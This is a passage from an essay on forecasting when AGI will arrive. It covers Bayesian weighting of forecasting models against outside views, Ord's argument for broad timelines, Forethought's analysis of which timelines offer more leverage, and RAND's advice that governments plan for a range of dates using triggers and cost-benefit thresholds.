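People often skip this step. Some adopt the 70% because they can't find a flaw in the model, and others find a flaw and then act as though AGI weren't coming. But the fallback is the probability the reader would give without the model, which is rarely zero. Davidson's semi-informative priors give about 5% for AGI by 2036, and the typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave roughly 20% by 2039.

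### Updating the trust

Now suppose a nearer prediction comes due. The model had given a 60% chance that AI would reach a certain test score this year, the outside view had given 20%, and AI reaches it. The model thought the result three times as likely, so the odds in its favour go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the reader's trust rises to 75%. The forecast becomes

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 10% = 55%.

If AI had missed the score, trust would have fallen to a third and the forecast to 30%.

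The 55% assumes that the two component forecasts stay the same. In practice, a surprising result often changes them too, since the model's builders may move their own dates earlier.

The method's main weakness is that the trust and the fallback are themselves judgments. The table shows how much they change the result when the model gives 70%.

| Trust in the model | Fallback of 5% | Fallback of 10% | Fallback of 30% |
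|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21% | 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| 75% | 54% | 55% | 60% |

Two people can both arrive at 40% for very different reasons. One may half trust the model, while the other mostly rejects it but expects AGI fairly soon anyway. Comparing their inputs to the calculation won't settle who is right, but they can use it to find where they disagree.

Bayes' rule also compares only the views the reader has listed. The AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's assessment suggested in November. If a reader's outside view had given it 1%, their trust in the model could rise from 50% to nearly 80%, even though the model had predicted badly. When every listed view gave the outcome a low probability, the reader should reserve some probability for an explanation that nobody has proposed yet.

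Predictions don't always resolve cleanly either. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months before it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In the two and a half months between the releases, five hours would have grown to 6.4 if horizons doubled every seven months and to 7.7 if they doubled every four. Both figures are inside the interval, so this measurement alone did little to distinguish the two trends.

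### The case for broad timelines

Toby Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, and gives two reasons in *Broad Timelines*. The first is that smart, well-informed people disagree too much for a narrow forecast to be reasonable. Someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that an equally well-informed opponent is very unlikely to be the one who sees more clearly, even though the opponent would be that person half the time. The second reason is that the experts' own forecasts are broad. Ord compares distributions that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves overlapped a lot. He suggests that averaging the three would be a reasonable choice for readers, which is the same calculation as above with three components instead of two.

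Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three years to a hundred.

A broad forecast can still favor short timelines, as Kokotajlo's does. Ord's first reason is stronger for an outsider than for someone with evidence the other side hasn't seen. New evidence should also change how much each component counts. Ord wrote before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reports moved many people toward shorter timelines.

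Most of Ord's essay is about planning, and he warns against two mistakes. One is to use the uncertainty as an excuse to pick a favourite date. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as if it won't erupt just because experts consider that outcome credible too. The other mistake is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. It probably won't until AGI is almost here, and by then only crude responses will be left.

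Ord also thinks people who work on AI risk may undervalue slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much influence. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Even if that chance were 50%, a book that would otherwise do three times as much good as someone's best quick project would still be the better choice. Ord guesses that when the option that looks best before considering timelines takes five to ten years to have its effect, it remains the best about half the time after considering them.

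### Where does effort count for most?

A commenter accepted many of Ord's points but thought that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because effort makes more difference if AGI comes early. The commenter argued that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, that it is easier to design plans for a world that resembles today's, and that early AGI is more dangerous, so there is more harm to prevent. The commenter also expected work aimed at early AGI to remain useful if AGI came late, while work aimed at late AGI would help less if it came early.

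Forethought's January 2026 research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* questions whether short timelines offer more leverage. It defines leverage as the impact a strategy would have if AGI arrived on a given schedule, leaving aside how likely that schedule is. It compares schedules in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Forethought agrees that early AGI is more neglected and more dangerous, but adds that a later date gives people time to gather resources and understand the problem. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times as large. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to step in, which would leave fewer good opportunities for each new person.

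The note's less familiar point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. Its two authors separately estimated how good that future would be under each timeline, considering dangers such as war and extreme concentration of power. Both rated 2035 best, one estimating it as 29% better than 2027 and the other as 54% better, mainly because a very sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize control. They rated 2045 lower than 2035 because they thought China would be more likely to lead by then and that power there was more likely to end up in very few hands.

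On these figures, people trying to prevent a takeover should focus on 2027 timelines only if they could reduce the risk about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case as with 2035 timelines. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately probably meet this condition. It is less convinced that funders do, because spending tens of billions of dollars well takes time. For work that tries to improve the future in other ways, it favours focusing on timelines of more than ten years.

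The estimates are very uncertain. The paper describes several of them as "illegible guesses" and says that estimates made on a different day could easily have put short timelines first. This doesn't undermine the claim in its title, which is only that the matter isn't obvious.

Researchers should also multiply each schedule's leverage by its probability, so when two schedules offer similar leverage, the choice depends on which is more likely. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point on the 2027 schedule and by 0.7 points on the 2035 one, where success is worth 1.29 times as much. Leverage is then 1 for 2027 and about 0.9 for 2035. If the researcher gives 2027 a 30% chance and 2035 a 40% chance, they should plan for 2035 (0.36 against 0.30). If they swap the two probabilities, they should plan for 2027 (0.40 against 0.27).

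Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks existing effort already leans too far toward early AGI, and in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* calls for work that would help if AGI takes 20 or 50 years, as well as work for the next ten. Ord suspects something similar but isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything people are working on. Another commenter on Ord's essay had the opposite impression, that researchers working on problems other than alignment almost never ask how anyone would solve them if AGI came soon.

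Both complaints could be true, but of different fields. Someone could check by listing projects and noting, for each, the date before which AGI must not arrive, but nobody seems to have done this.

A movement can prepare for several timelines more easily than one person can. One writer on AI governance argues that funders should cover the whole range of dates, while individuals should usually choose one date and try to finish their part of the work by then. That seems sensible as long as they don't all choose the same date.

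### RAND's findings and advice

Governments also have to plan for the whole range, and the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues is mostly addressed to them. Sarma and colleagues consider the methods of AGI forecasting immature. Small teams or single authors build the influential models, and outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. Titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model is the kind of check Sarma and colleagues want, but it happened because one physicist took an interest. They consider trends in computing power and investment fairly dependable signals, but think specific dates are weak ones.

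They also worry about whether tests are independent of the companies being tested. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day the company announced o3's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a Llama 4 model in a public ranking. Forecasters use such scores to check their predictions, so a compromised test can make a bad forecast look good.

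The review has a smaller version of the same problem. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of its text, and people directed the work and checked the references. Sarma and colleagues disclose this and report seeing no consistent slant in the models' errors, though they accept that the models may share blind spots.

The review seems to overstate one piece of evidence, the general move toward earlier dates. It treats this move as a strong signal because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it independently. But it also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they can make the same errors. If so, the methods are less independent than this argument requires.

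Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace, became an industry target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of early AGI might attract money and bring the date forward, or alarm governments into slowing development. This makes forecasts harder to score. If a forecast of AGI in 2028 leads to regulation that delays AGI past that year, the forecast will be wrong even though the forecaster may have understood the technology well.

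For these reasons, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to ask how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Military planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Some investments, such as technical staff in government and independent testing of AI systems, are useful whenever AGI arrives. Other policies should respond to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should be based on what AI can do, even before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for observed effects on jobs, provided governments have built the programmes beforehand.

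They also recommend setting triggers in advance, observable events that would make planners reconsider their assumptions but wouldn't set off automatic responses. AI has passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed, partly because people disputed what each one meant.

### Have the triggers gone off?

According to the review, planners should revise a forecast of late AGI if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

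The first has happened in at least one narrow sense, since Claude's Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP would have taken a skilled person far more than a few weeks. But most software has vaguer goals than a formal proof, and other people have to use and maintain it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents do substantially worse when METR grades their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. Time horizons can't settle the matter yet. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from less than a day of work to more than a week and a half, and Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

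Public evidence doesn't show whether the second trigger has been met. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, but that doesn't show what share of the work AI does. If AI did a share s of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, researchers would get through their work 1/(1 − s) times as fast. The tenfold speed-up that Cotra infers for Anthropic's researchers would then mean that AI does 90% of the work. But AI could also make people ten times as fast at every task while a person still directs each one, in which case it wouldn't have fully taken over any task. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to record how many experiments and code changes AI agents carry out, which would help to answer the question. However, METR had to leave out most of its best evidence at Anthropic's request.

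A related threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is easier to apply. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. She thought METR's findings already met it. Four days after her post, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had seen from current ones. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant despite its limitations, and notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

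This is more than enough to require a reassessment, which was the triggers' only purpose. An official who assumed at the start of 2026 that AGI couldn't arrive before 2040 should drop that assumption, but shouldn't start assuming that AGI will arrive in 2028.

Both of RAND's triggers can only move a forecast earlier, so planners also need some that would move it later. Reaching the end of 2028 without AGI would be a poor choice, because the version of Kokotajlo's distribution that Ord discusses gave that a 73% chance. If an outside view gives it 97%, someone who trusted the two equally should lower their trust in Kokotajlo's only from 50% to 43%. It would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic's models improved at their old pace throughout 2027 while its researchers used more AI than ever.

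### Which mistake costs more?

If AGI arrives early and governments have rejected short timelines, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while officials improvise rules. If governments wrongly believe in short timelines, they may pass hasty rules that protect large companies from smaller rivals, restrict open-source software, or block defensive uses of AI. Sarma and colleagues note that this second kind of harm is easy to underrate because nobody can count the inventions that never happened. Individuals can also lose a lot if they abandon a degree or spend their savings because they wrongly expect AGI soon. Advocates of short timelines can lose credibility. After the misreporting of *AI 2027*, Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes uneventfully.

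It helps to judge preparations for early AGI one measure at a time. Suppose a measure costs c whether or not AGI comes early, and prevents a loss of L if it does. The measure is worth taking if the probability of early AGI is greater than c/L. A common argument holds that governments should plan for early AGI because being unprepared is much worse than being overprepared. Sarma and colleagues point out that, taken to extremes, this argument could justify almost any precaution.

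A testing programme that costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 10 is worth having if early AGI is more than 10% likely. An emergency restriction that costs 5 and would prevent the same loss is worth having only if early AGI is more than 50% likely. The reader whose forecast rose from 40% to 55% should already have supported the testing programme and should now support the restriction too. Someone whose forecast is 25% should support only the testing programme.

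L has to be the loss that the measure would prevent, not the whole catastrophe. If a programme lowers the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand, L is a thousandth of the loss that disaster would cause. L also depends on timing. Training a generation of government specialists would prevent very little if AGI came next year, so a planner who takes seriously the possibility of AGI in 2027 should begin with measures that take effect quickly.

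Many decisions don't depend on the exact forecast. A campaigner for a pause in AI development complains that timelines get far too much attention, and that people give up promising projects because they wouldn't peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster but worse. They would do better to count the good a project does in each year before AGI arrives. A commenter replied that detailed forecasts have helped persuade governments and the public to take AGI seriously. Both points seem right, but the campaigner's is more useful to someone choosing what to work on.

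Steps that people can't undo need stronger justification than steps they can. Someone who thinks AGI is 40% likely by 2036 can reasonably support a testing programme, learn some AI safety in the evenings, and keep paying into a pension.
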